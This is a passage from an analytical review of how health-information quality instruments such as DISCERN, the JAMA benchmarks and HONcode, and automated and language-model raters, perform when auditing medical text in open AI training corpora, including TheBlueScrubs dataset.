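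Kappa also depends on the proportion of good and bad pages in the sample. If the raters had agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, with the same 10 disagreements, expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A team that reports a high kappa for an evenly mixed sample could get a much lower one from a corpus in which bad pages are rare.

For scales with more than two points, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters.

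For total scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pages:

ICC = variance between pages / (variance between pages + variance from rater error)

Suppose the pages' true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 points and rater error has a standard deviation of 7. The intraclass correlation is then 144 / (144 + 49), or about 0.75. If the same raters make errors of the same size on a more uniform set of pages, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5.5, the correlation drops to about 0.38. Both spreads are realistic. Wilhelm and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 12 points across psychosis websites of many kinds, and Oyama and colleagues reported 5.5 across Japanese clinics that all sold similar drugs.

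Some versions of this measure, including the "consistency" type that Wilhelm and colleagues used, ignore a constant difference between raters. If one rater scored every page 10 points higher than another rater did, the result would still be a perfect 1. That is fine for ranking pages, but a 10-point difference would put many of them in a different quality band.

### How well do raters agree?

In the original validation study, *DISCERN* (1999), weighted kappa for the overall rating was 0.53 among the expert panel, 0.40 among professionals who provide health information and 0.23 among members of self-help groups. By a common convention, the first score shows moderate agreement and the other two only fair agreement. Agreement was lowest among the self-help group members, even though DISCERN was meant partly for patients. The study concluded that the instrument was reliable, but that patients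 would use it better with training.

In recent studies, professional raters have mostly agreed more closely. Oyama and colleagues scored 87 web pages on which Japanese clinics offered GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and obesity medicines, for unapproved use in weight loss. The mean total score was 32.6, which is "poor", and agreement between raters averaged a kappa of 0.663. Two obstetricians agreed slightly more closely when they rated Japanese websites about a blood test for chromosomal conditions in the fetus (Kohari, Okuhara and Shirabe, 2026, *Comprehensiveness, quality, and readability of non-invasive prenatal testing information*).

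*A Quality Assessment and Evaluation of Credible Online Dietary Resources* (Rhys-Jones, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025) found that raters agreed less when a patient was included. A dietitian and a gastroenterologist rated 12 websites with dietary advice for people with an ileoanal pouch, which surgeons construct after removing the large bowel. A patient then independently rated six of them. The two clinicians gave similar scores, but on most of the questions where the raters differed, the patient's score was higher.

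| Study | Raters | Pages rated by all of them | Agreement on DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Christensen (2005) | Two health professionals | 24 | Correlation of 0.86 |
| Griffiths and Christensen (2005) | Three people with a history of depression | 24 | Correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Stern and colleagues | Two of the researchers | 16 | ICC of 0.98 |
| Oyama and colleagues | Two physicians | 20 | Average kappa of 0.663 |
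| Kohari and colleagues | Two obstetricians | 12 | Average weighted kappa of 0.70 |
| Rhys-Jones and colleagues | Dietitian, gastroenterologist, patient | 6 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A correlation or intraclass correlation for total scores is usually higher than a kappa for individual questions, because errors on separate questions partly cancel out when the scores are added.

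The samples are also small. In Wilhelm and colleagues' study, three people rated 25 psychosis websites in 2014 and three rated them in 2018, with one psychiatrist taking part both times. The mean score was 43.96 out of 75. They describe agreement between raters on the total score as good, but the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) ran from "moderate" to "good". The intervals for the reliability questions and the overall rating ran from "poor" to "good".

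Several of these studies measured agreement between raters on only some of their sites. Stern and colleagues double-rated 16 of their 76 sites, and one person scored the rest alone. Oyama and colleagues double-rated 20 of 87, after the second physician had spent an hour in a training meeting and another hour on a pilot. That is still better than having a single medical expert rate all the sites, a common earlier practice that Craigie, Loader and colleagues criticised in *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* (2002).

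DISCERN is reliable enough for an audit if a few similar, trained professionals rate the pages and the auditor wants an average for many pages. A score for one page from one untrained person is much less reliable. Even if two physicians agree perfectly that the cinnamon page has references, dates and a clear aim, their agreement does not show whether cinnamon cures diabetes.

### What DISCERN was never meant to judge

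Charnock says that DISCERN "cannot be used to assess the scientific quality or accuracy of the evidence" behind a publication, because a rater would have to check other sources. The instructions for individual questions repeat this warning. A high score for sources doesn't mean that the information is accurate, and a high score for dates doesn't mean that it is current. The questions on benefits and risks can't show whether the author has listed them all.

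The handbook leaves some room for confusion because Charnock also writes that raters can use DISCERN to assess "the most common causes of inaccurate or unreliable information", such as bias or a lack of sources. This is reasonable advice for a cautious reader, but a page can be accurate despite having one of these faults, or inaccurate without any of them.

Some later researchers have treated the advice as a test of accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe DISCERN as helping to determine "whether the content contains common forms of misinformation or inaccuracies", and report its scores under the heading "Reliability and accuracy". *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) used it "to evaluate the accuracy and comprehensiveness" of AI answers about a lung disease. *Analysis of the quality, accuracy, and readability of patient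 information* (2023), a study of websites about polycystic ovary syndrome, instead misdescribes the questions. It says the 16 questions assess authorship, attribution, currency and ownership, which are essentially the JAMA benchmarks, and it lists question 9 as being about how effective a treatment is, when it is about how the treatment works.

Other researchers have been more careful to distinguish these scores from accuracy. Rhys-Jones and colleagues state that DISCERN does not judge scientific accuracy. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Principles for Health-Related Information* (2025) tested a newer instrument on YouTube videos about breast cancer and used separate scales for accuracy and potential harm.

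Yang and colleagues also had their paediatricians rate accuracy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the chatbots, all 2024 versions, Bing AI had a median DISCERN total of 42 and ChatGPT had 32. Almost all of Bing's lead came from the first eight questions, and Yang and colleagues say it cited sources best. But both had a median accuracy rating of 4, and ChatGPT received slightly more of the top ratings. A researcher who used DISCERN to measure accuracy would therefore have wrongly concluded that Bing was clearly more accurate.

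### Do higher scores go with better medicine?

A score that doesn't measure accuracy directly could still help predict it. Several teams have tested this by comparing scores, or single features of a page, with an expert's assessment of the content.

The results for the JAMA benchmarks are discouraging. In *Quality of web based information on treatment of depression*, Griffiths and Christensen (2000) assessed 21 popular sites against clinical guidelines, on other relevant issues, and with an overall subjective rating. The guideline score correlated with the other two, but none of the three correlated with an accountability score based on the JAMA criteria. The result offers some support for expert global ratings, but it doesn't support judging quality by counting authors and references.

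Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, reached a similar conclusion with 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprains and emergency contraception. They checked whether each site named its source, gave dates and graded the strength of its evidence. All three features correlated only slightly or at best moderately with how much of the relevant guideline the site covered. Naming a source was too common to help much, since 113 of the sites did it, so at least 42 of the 50 sites with the worst coverage must have too.

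Two studies tested longer lists of features. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, examined 100 pages about fever in children and found that the HONcode logo, a .org web address and a copyright notice were each associated with greater accuracy. An author's medical credentials were not, and neither advertising nor a missing date indicated inaccuracy. Frické, Fallis and colleagues (2005), in *Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome*, had orthopaedic surgeons judge 116 sites about that wrist condition and tested 29 features. A high Google rating, many links from other sites and an unbiased presentation indicated accuracy, but medical credentials again did not.

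The useful features differed between the fever and wrist studies, which is a reason not to rely on any of them. Testing 29 features on one set of sites is also likely to turn up one or two that seem to work by chance. The HONcode logo, for example, was associated with accuracy in the fever study, but in *Anaesthesia for total hip and knee replacement*, a review of patient information, certified sites did not have significantly higher DISCERN scores.

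The evidence on links is more consistent. In 2005, Griffiths and Christensen found a correlation of 0.59 between a depression site's agreement with guidelines and its Google PageRank, a score based on how many important pages link to it. (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Common Crawl also uses links to choose pages, though with a different formula, so it may unintentionally favour better medical sites. But the studies are two decades old, and website owners have since had a strong incentive to learn how to attract links.

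DISCERN does much better than the JAMA benchmarks in the same 2005 study, which is also the best test of DISCERN's validity. Two health professionals scored 24 depression websites against guidelines, counting how many of 20 recommendations each site correctly endorsed. Other people rated the same sites with DISCERN, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 when the DISCERN raters were health professionals and 0.62 when they were people with a history of depression. With only 24 sites, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Griffiths and Christensen also mention three earlier studies; two found an association and one found no clear relationship.

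For both groups, question 3, on relevance, had the strongest correlation with the guideline score, at 0.88 for the professionals and 0.68 for the others. Question 5, on dates, had the weakest, at 0.37 and 0.18, neither of them statistically significant. A rater can answer question 5 by looking for a number, but question 3 asks whether the recommendations are realistic and appropriate. Someone who knows how doctors treat depression may well use that knowledge to answer it. If so, part of the instrument's validity comes from the rater's expertise and would be lost if someone without that expertise used it.

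Other studies report stronger correlations. *Quality of internet information on depression for lay people* reports a correlation of 0.935 between DISCERN and a checklist of facts about depression. Wilhelm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between DISCERN and a 50-item checklist for psychosis. But their raters filled in both forms for each site, so a good impression from one could easily carry over to the other. Their checklist also has sections on credibility, currency and objectivity, which overlap with DISCERN's questions.

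### Coverage is not accuracy

All the DISCERN studies above and the study by Kunst and colleagues share a more serious limitation, which is that their measures of content mostly reward a site for the correct things it includes. Kunst and colleagues call their measure "accuracy", but it is the proportion of guideline statements that appear on the site. On a 20-point scale like the one Griffiths and Christensen used, a page with twelve correct points would score 12 even if it also told readers to stop taking a drug they need, while a page with five correct points and no errors would score 5.

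DISCERN also rewards coverage. A page that covers benefits, risks, alternatives and daily life in more detail will score higher, and will probably include more of the guideline's recommendations. The correlation of 0.80 may largely reflect thoroughness, which raises both scores. In the sample of depression sites, the average guideline score was 3.6 out of 20, so many of the sites must have contained very little of the recommended information and would score badly on almost any measure of content.

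Kohari and colleagues found that websites can cover more of the recommended information than others and still contain inaccuracies and exaggerations. In Japan, a committee certifies clinics to offer the prenatal blood test, but some clinics sell it without certification. The websites of four uncertified clinics contained such errors, yet they covered an average of 10.5 out of 20 recommended points, compared with 7.4 for 33 certified clinics. The uncertified sites had a lower average DISCERN score (38.5, compared with 42.6), but one of them scored 46, above the certified average. Four websites are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a misleading site can outscore the average certified clinic's site on both measures.

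The pages of clinics selling GLP-1 drugs show the reverse. Oyama and colleagues found exaggerated claims on 83% of the pages, most often that patients needn't diet or exercise. DISCERN scores were also low, so an auditor using DISCERN would have been right to be suspicious. But the pages' highest average score, 3.96 out of 5, was for explaining how the treatment works, and a clinic can do that very well while overselling the treatment.

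To test whether DISCERN can detect false claims, researchers would have to ask physicians to list every false statement on a large set of pages, then check whether low-scoring pages contain more of them. They should compare pages of similar length, because a longer page has more room for both good information and mistakes. None of the studies above did this. They support using DISCERN as a rough guide to how fully a page covers its subject, but they don't show whether it can help find errors.

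### The case for the instruments

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that critics fault them for failing at a task they weren't designed for. Charnock designed DISCERN for readers who have no specialist knowledge and nothing else to consult, but who can still see whether the author mentions side effects or acknowledges other treatments. The form, the British Library and the University of Oxford's *An instrument for judging the quality of written consumer health information* (1997), carries a disclaimer calling it "a general, educational tool" primarily for patients.

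This kind of quality matters in its own right. A leaflet on prostate surgery could contain no false statements and still fail to tell a man that he could safely wait. A rater using DISCERN's questions 12 and 14 would notice the omission, but a fact-checker looking only for false statements would miss it. DISCERN can also be used where no agreed answers exist. Rhys-Jones and colleagues could not have scored pouch diets against an evidence-based dietary guideline, because there isn't one.

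Use of the tools has moved far from this purpose. According to *What is health information quality?*, the JAMA benchmarks had about 1,100 citations in the scientific literature and DISCERN about 600, but there were no data on how many people looking for health information had ever used either. The article also notes that HONcode began as a way to help organisations build better websites. Researchers became the main visible users of all three, and they often wanted to judge the information itself.

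The defence is sound, but it also means that auditors can't use these instruments for the most tempting purpose, which is to estimate how many pages in a corpus are inaccurate. If DISCERN measures how well a page supports a patient's choice, an auditor can use it only to report how well the pages in a corpus support such choices.

### Forum posts and research abstracts

DISCERN suits only part of a corpus, even as a measure of support for patients. Charnock defines a publication as a written document that gives health consumers information about treatment choices, such as a leaflet, a book or a magazine article. A corpus also contains patients' forum posts, which usually have a different purpose, and research abstracts, which are written for different readers.

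| DISCERN questions | Patient's forum post | Abstract of a drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Aims | Rarely apply, as few people state aims in a post | Apply |
| 3. Relevance | Applies if the post answers someone's question | Does not apply, as the readers are researchers |
| 4–5. Sources and their dates | Do not apply, as the writer's experience is the source | Do not apply, as the trial is the source and the references are in the full paper |
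| 6. Balance | Unfair, as raters must mark down reliance on a single case | Only partly applies, as the abstract reports a single study |
| 7. Further help | Rarely applies | Does not apply |
| 8. Uncertainty | Rarely applies | Applies |
| 9–11. Mechanism, benefits, risks | Apply to whatever the writer experienced | Benefits and risks apply; mechanism often does not |
| 12. No treatment | Rarely applies | Applies only if some patients went untreated |
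| 13–15. Quality of life, choice, shared decisions | Only quality of life is likely to apply | Quality of life applies if the trial measured it; the others do not |

Researchers usually avoid the problem by leaving such documents out. Stern and colleagues excluded blogs, discussion boards and pages for health professionals, and they had to reword DISCERN's treatment questions to fit advice on preventing infection. Keselman and colleagues tried DISCERN on their diabetes pages but gave up because they could not apply it fairly to newspaper articles and patient testimonials, although Charnock's definition does include newspaper articles. The researchers who studied AI answers about lung disease applied DISCERN only to the questions about treatment. Yang and colleagues scored all 25 of their answers, even though a perfect answer to one of the questions, "When is world prematurity day", is just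 a date and would earn almost no points.

The JAMA benchmarks have similar gaps. A forum user may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and an abstract often omits the funding statement that appears in the full paper.

Charnock allows raters to leave out a question that doesn't apply, but also insists on using the instrument as a whole. If a rater drops half the questions, the total can't be compared with a leaflet's. Keeping them all is worse, because a potentially helpful post can score very low. One example is a post that reads, in full, "Metformin gave me stomach cramps for two weeks, then they stopped." Upset stomachs are a common side effect of the drug, and the post might reassure a patient who was about to give up on it. It would get a 5 for risks and mostly 1s for everything else, for a total in the low twenties, which is "very poor" and well below the cinnamon page's 49.

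## Can software apply these instruments to millions of pages?

At ten minutes a page, one person working full-time would need more than 900 years to score the 11.5 million health documents in one open medical corpus. Software can score them in weeks. But a program that reproduced people's DISCERN ratings perfectly would still give the cinnamon page 49 out of 80. An automated rater therefore has to agree with the medical evidence as well as with human raters, but researchers have mostly tested only the latter.

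### Programs trained on HONcode

Sondhi, Vydiswaran and Zhai (2012), in *Reliability Prediction of Webpages in the Medical Domain*, trained a program to separate reliable from unreliable pages. They took 180 reliable pages from 32 websites that held the Health On the Net Foundation's HONcode certificate. The foundation didn't name the sites that failed, so the researchers searched Google for the same diseases, sometimes adding words such as "miracle" or "cure", and picked 180 pages that clearly broke the code.

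The program, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. It could use a page's links, layout and word counts, commercial terms such as "buy" and "cheap", and the site's PageRank. It was right on 80% of pages from websites outside its training set. It was just as accurate using only word counts, but its accuracy fell to 61% using only links.

Sondhi and colleagues then ran a more cautious version on 100 pages from each of ten other websites. It labelled 98% of the Mayo Clinic's pages reliable, and none of the pages from a site that sold medications. But it also labelled as unreliable 35% of the pages from cancer.gov, the US National Cancer Institute's site. A filter that deleted those pages would remove a lot of good cancer information from a corpus.

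Fernández-Pichel, Losada and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Prediction for Health-related Content*, repeated the work with new code and reached 98% on the same 360 pages. They attributed the improvement to differences in set-up. One such difference may have been that pages from the same website ended up in both the training and test sets, which Sondhi and colleagues had prevented.

The method did much worse on 13,486 Common Crawl pages that paid online workers had rated for trustworthiness, even though Fernández-Pichel and colleagues retrained it on those pages and left out those with middling ratings. About 27% of the pages counted as unreliable. The most accurate version was right 75% of the time, but calling every page reliable would have been right 73% of the time. Among the versions that put more weight on catching unreliable pages, the best had an F1 score of 0.45. (F1 runs from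 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.) Flagging every page as unreliable would have scored 0.42. Inconsistent ratings may explain part of the failure, but an auditor should still distrust any accuracy figure from a small, evenly split set of pages.

In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, Boyer and Dolamic (2015) trained a separate classifier for each HONcode principle. They worked at the foundation, so they could use the passages its reviewers had saved as proof that a site complied. They compared the classifiers' results with a senior reviewer's for 27 websites.

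One version found contact details on 18 of the 26 sites that had them, with no false detections. The classifiers did worst on the principle most directly about medical content, that claims about treatments should rest on evidence. The better version identified 12 sites as meeting it, but only 5 of them did. Dates were also a problem at first, partly because the software discarded numbers and so couldn't recognise "07/07/2012" without words such as "last updated" beside it. The best version found dates on 5 of 21 sites. When Boyer and Dolamic classified single sentences instead of whole pages, the software found dates on 20 of the 21, with six false detections.

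Even the foundation's senior reviewers didn't always agree. Three of them assessed 36 sites, and their kappa ranged from 0.76 for references to −0.11 for the principle that a site should support a patient's relationship with a doctor, not replace it. They agreed on that principle 80% of the time, which is no more than chance would produce. A program can hardly learn to apply a principle from the ratings of reviewers who don't apply it consistently themselves.

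### A neural network for DISCERN

*AutoDiscern* (Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer, 2020) automated five of the DISCERN questions. Two master's students trained for two months, then scored 269 pages about treatments for breast cancer, arthritis and depression. Kinkead and colleagues reduced the scores to pass or fail and trained a neural network to predict them. The network weighted each sentence, so they could see which sentences had most influenced the result.

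The network was right 81% of the time on average. Kinkead and colleagues compare this with 94% for the students, but that is how often each student agreed with the average of both students' marks, which includes their own. A more informative comparison is with a rule that ignores the page and always gives the more common mark. The pass rates below combine Kinkead and colleagues' figures for each disease.

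| DISCERN question | Pages that pass | Accuracy of always giving the more common mark | Accuracy of AutoDiscern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Sources | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| 5. Dates | 23% | 77% | 83% |
| 9. Mechanism | 54% | 54% | 78% |
| 10. Benefits | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 11. Risks | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The network clearly beats the rule on mechanism and risks, but not on sources or benefits. (The comparison is a little harsh for sources, since a rule that fails every page would never find one with references, and the network can.)

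The sentence weights show that the network often relied on surface cues. For dates, it gave high weights to lines such as "Review Date: 3/8/2013" but also to "All rights reserved." For risks, it often picked out headings containing "side effects". A page that gave false reassurance under such a heading might well pass. Kinkead and colleagues did not try to check accuracy, which they call a much harder problem.

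A shortage of scored pages has held back automated scoring. *Vec4Cred* lists seven datasets used in the main automated approaches, and five of them contain fewer than 800 pages or texts. *Development of a robust corpus for automated evaluation of online health information* (E, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later collection of Chinese material, built for training automated DISCERN raters.

### Language models as raters

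A researcher can ask a large language model to score a page without first training it on scored pages. Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, did this with ChatGPT for 75 websites about type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT gave the sites a mean DISCERN total of 58.5 ("good"), while three human raters gave them a mean of 42.6 ("fair").

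ChatGPT also ranked the sites differently from the human raters, so an auditor could not correct its scores just by subtracting 16 points. Its scores correlated at only 0.20 with the human average, whereas the scores of pairs of human raters correlated at 0.88 to 0.92. The prompt may partly explain the difference, because Srinivasan and colleagues gave ChatGPT a web address and asked for a total out of 80 without including DISCERN's scoring rules or asking for an answer to each question.

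Blackman and colleagues tested whether better prompts would bring models' DISCERN scores closer to human scores. They gave three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3, archived copies of 42 pages for which other researchers had published human scores. Asking each question separately and adding guidance improved agreement only modestly. All three models overrated bad pages and underrated good ones, which would make it harder for an auditor to find the worst pages.

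The models' scores also changed from one run to the next. When Blackman and colleagues scored nine of the pages ten times each, the gap between a page's highest and lowest totals averaged 17.5 points and reached 43. Most DISCERN bands are about 12 points wide, so the same page could be "poor" in one run and "good" in another. Averaging the runs didn't bring the scores closer to the human ones, so random variation can't be the only reason they differ.

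Some models may do much better than these. In *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models*, researchers had twenty models apply DISCERN to videos that experts had already rated. Agreement with the experts ranged from −1.10 to 0.82 on a variant of kappa, and adding scoring guidelines to the prompt helped. All twenty models tended to give higher scores than the experts. An auditor could choose the best model but should confirm its performance on a fresh set of pages, since the top result among twenty is probably partly due to luck.

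A model can also explain a wrong score convincingly. *Assessing the accuracy and reasoning of using ChatGPT to evaluate the quality of health news* gives an F1 score of 0.82 for ChatGPT's ratings of how stories dealt with cost, but below 0.5 for benefits, conflicts and quality. Its explanations still scored 2.9 out of 3 for consistency.

### What plain text leaves out

Most of these researchers gave their raters whole web pages, but a rater working from a training corpus would have only the extracted text. *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information* (Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty, 2025) shows what difference this might make. Two physicians had watched TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome and rated them with DISCERN. Arcot and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot transcripts of 69 of the videos.

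Across all the videos, each model's scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.60 to 0.65. The correlation was about 0.7 for the 43 videos by people without a medical background, but only about 0.3 for the 26 by people with one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave the medical creators' videos a median of 2.6 and the other videos 1.5. ChatGPT's medians were much closer together, at 1.75 and 1.4.

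Arcot and colleagues suggest that the models handle technical language poorly. They also point out that the physicians could see the presenters' credentials and visual aids, which may have biased their ratings. Working from transcripts, the models could have missed real quality or avoided favouring a doctor's appearance. The weaker correlation may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 26 medical videos.

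Web pages lose different cues when software turns them into text.

| Cue | Why it matters to a rater | What happens in a text corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Byline | The JAMA benchmarks and HONcode require a named, qualified author | It survives in the article's text, but extraction may drop it from a header or author box |
| Date | DISCERN, the JAMA benchmarks and HONcode all ask for dates | A single "last reviewed" line in a footer may disappear |
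| Seal | A logo shows HONcode certification | It disappears |
| Links | Sondhi and colleagues counted them and looked for contact and privacy pages | The linked words may remain, but usually not the addresses behind them |
| Advertising | HONcode requires sites to separate it from content | Banners disappear, while sales talk in the article stays |
| Owner and funding | HONcode and the JAMA benchmarks require disclosure | The details are often on another page, which the corpus stores separately or not at all |

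A rater that marks a document down for having no author or date may be penalizing it for details that the extraction software removed. Two corpora built from the same pages with different extraction tools could get different scores. If the corpus keeps each page's web address, an auditor can look up the original HTML in Common Crawl and recover some of the missing cues.

Sondhi and colleagues' program would have performed nearly as well without links and layout, since word counts alone worked as well as all the features together. But word counts reflect how a page is written, so the program could miss a false promise if the author avoids "miracle" and "buy now" and uses the vocabulary of a hospital leaflet instead.

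### TheBlueScrubs

Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, came closest to rating the medical part of a whole training corpus. They searched SlimPajama for medical documents using a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. They trained it on 30,000 medical texts, including research abstracts, encyclopaedia entries, and questions and answers, and 30,000 other texts. The classifier processed all of SlimPajama in under a day on eight high-end chips, whereas they expected a small neural network to take nine days and do no better.

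The collection includes only documents to which the classifier gave at least an 80% probability of being medical. These total 11.5 million documents and 25.1 billion tokens, about 4% of SlimPajama. The threshold is 80% because many documents between 50% and 80% were low-quality, tangential or ambiguous. This is reasonable for a training set, but it makes the collection less suitable for an audit, because it removed some of the worst health text before anyone rated its quality.

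Felipe and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to score each document from 1 to 5 for medical relevance, for precision and factual detail, and for safety and ethical standards. They didn't use DISCERN or any other established instrument. In the prompt, they described each criterion in a sentence and asked the model for a number without an explanation. They described the safety criterion as "how well the content upholds medical safety and ethical standards".

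At first, they couldn't extract a score from about 20% of the answers. They solved this by taking the probability that the model assigned to each of the five numbers and calculating the average:

score = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

If the model gives a 70% probability to 5, 20% to 4 and 10% to 1, the score is 3.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.4. This method always produces a number, but it can hide uncertainty. A document for which the model splits the probability equally between 1 and 5 gets a 3, the same score as a document for which it puts all the probability on 3.

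The documents averaged 4.61 out of 5 for factual precision and 4.60 for safety, and 62% scored 5 for safety. Llama rated only 1.8% of the 3.4 million documents about cancer as unsafe, meaning a score of 2 or less. Felipe and colleagues take these results as a sign that most of the collection is high quality and clinically appropriate.

### Did anyone check the scores?

Three clinicians rated a random sample of 60 texts as low, neutral or high for relevance and for safety. The paper's abstract reports "high concordance" with Llama's scores. Llama's relevance scores mostly rose with the clinicians' ratings, but Felipe and colleagues say the pattern was less clear for safety and that Llama missed a small number of texts that at least one other rater had scored as unsafe.

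A random sample of 60 is too small to show how many unsafe texts Llama misses. If 1.8% of texts are unsafe, as Llama's scores for cancer imply, a sample of that size will contain about one on average, and a third of such samples will contain none. To estimate the model's sensitivity, clinicians would have to read a much larger sample with many unsafe texts, including some that Llama had scored highly.

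Felipe and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians to review factual precision because people would find it hard to judge consistently without reference material. Llama had no reference material either, but it gave 68% of the documents a perfect score for factual precision. An auditor can't use those scores as evidence that the documents are accurate.

### Imitating Llama

Scoring the collection took 27 days on eight chips, so Felipe and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 149 million parameters, to predict Llama's safety scores. They trained it on 83,636 documents, half of which had a score of 2 or less. On new documents, the small model's AUC was 0.964. Given a random document that Llama rated unsafe and a random one that it rated safe, the small model would give the unsafe one a lower score about 96% of the time.

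That AUC shows that the small model imitates Llama well, but it was computed using Llama's scores as the correct answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are dangerous, and Llama flags 60 of them along with 20 harmless ones. A small model that imitated Llama perfectly would flag the same 80 documents and have an AUC of 1.0, but it would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous documents. More training on Llama's scores would not reveal these mistakes, because the small model would be learning to repeat them.

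Even judged only as an imitation of Llama, the small model would raise many false alarms, because unsafe documents are rare. An AUC of 0.964 roughly corresponds to catching 90% of unsafe documents and passing 90% of safe ones. If 1.8% of documents were unsafe, only 14% of the documents flagged at those rates would be unsafe by Llama's standard.

Felipe and colleagues also tested the collection as training material. They chose 2 billion tokens from documents with high relevance and safety scores of at least 4, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, further. They trained a second copy on 2 billion tokens from the Unified Medical Language System, a large reference collection of medical terms. Across ten sets of medical exam questions, the model trained on TheBlueScrubs averaged 67.9% and the one trained on medical terms averaged 64.3%. But the original model, with no extra training,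 averaged 67.5%. Most of the apparent advantage came from the damage that the medical terms did to the other copy. (On a separate set of questions written by a GPT model, the copy trained on medical terms was slightly ahead.)

The experiment also can't show whether the safety scores helped, because Felipe and colleagues did not train a model on medical documents chosen without those scores. Better exam results would not have shown that the model's advice was safer, because exam questions test knowledge.

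### Checking claims against references

A rater that scores a whole document at once has only the text and what it learned in training. If it responds mainly to style, it will score the cinnamon page well for its plain prose and eight footnotes. A model as large as Llama 3.1 70B has learned a lot about medicine, and may well give the page a low score for telling diabetics to stop taking metformin. But some of its knowledge came from the web, so it could fail to mark a page down for a myth that many other pages repeat.

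The alternative is to check what the document says against a trusted source. An automated fact-checker starts by extracting claims that make sense on their own. It has to turn "It worked for me, and it will reverse yours in eight weeks" into "Cinnamon capsules reverse type 2 diabetes in eight weeks." It also has to keep qualifiers such as "in mice" and recognise when an author quotes a claim to reject it, or it will flag articles that debunk cinnamon cures.

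The fact-checker then searches a library of guidelines and systematic reviews for passages about the claim. The auditor has to choose the library and its cut-off date, which determine what counts as the best evidence and as of when. Finally, a model compares the claim with the passages and classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. A reviewer can read the passages to see the basis for that classification, which is impossible with only a score of 4.4.

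An earlier paper, *Gauging the Internet Doctor* by Vydiswaran, Zhai and Roth, examined whether software could use "community knowledge" to judge how trustworthy a single medical claim was. Community knowledge is a poor substitute for guidelines if a useless remedy has many enthusiastic users.

Recent tests give some idea of how well models reach the verdict. In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025), seven language models answered about 80% of 150 health questions correctly, although their accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Newer models may well do better. Four search engines answered 50–70% correctly, and often fell short because their results didn't address the question. A fact-checker's search for evidence could have the same problem.

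Questions like these come ready-made, so they don't test whether a model can extract the claims from a long page. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* has the same limitation, because it tested four models on 2,708 ready-made true and false items from websites that refute rumours. These items may also be unusually easy, since the refutations were already online and could have been in the models' training data.

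Small error rates add up when a page contains many claims. Suppose a page makes ten claims, all true, and a fact-checker judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will clear all ten only 11% of the time. At 99% accuracy per claim, it will still wrongly flag about one such page in ten.

Cost is the other obstacle. At ten claims per document, TheBlueScrubs would contain 115 million claims, each needing its own search and verdict. A random sample of 2,000 documents would contain only 20,000. Software could check them all, and physicians could review the ones it marks as false and some of those it passes.

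## What medical text do open training corpora contain?

Health makes up roughly 6% of the web text in open corpora. If that share holds in FineWeb, about 900 billion of its 15 trillion tokens are health text. Some corpora also contain millions of journal articles. Counting this material is much easier than finding out how much of it is wrong. The most direct evidence on errors covers only retracted papers and twelve disputed claims.

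### Health text from the web

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl into 24 topics. Health made up 6.5% of the corpus, compared with 8.1% for entertainment and 7.9% for politics. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. On pages that Llama labeled with fairly high confidence, the classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues later used a faster version of this classifier to sort Dolma 3.

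The 6.5% depends on what the researchers counted as medical. Each page has one label, for its most prominent topic, so a page of recipes for diabetics might count as food, and one about exercises for back pain as sport. TheBlueScrubs, with its stricter threshold, amounts to about 4% of SlimPajama.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, found similar shares in French. Health accounts for 6.3% of the words in the French part of FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus of web pages, and 8.1% in FinePDFs, a corpus of PDF files from the web. They also sorted the health documents by kind.

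| Kind of health document (French) | FineWeb-2 | FinePDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, policy and programmes | 21.9% | 29.9% |
| Patient education and lifestyle | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| Commercial and promotional | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Wellness, supplements and alternative medicine | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Health services and facilities | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Training for health workers | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Clinical guidelines | 3.3% | 9.1% |
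| Drugs, trials and regulation | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Biomedical science | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 15.2% | 19.4% |

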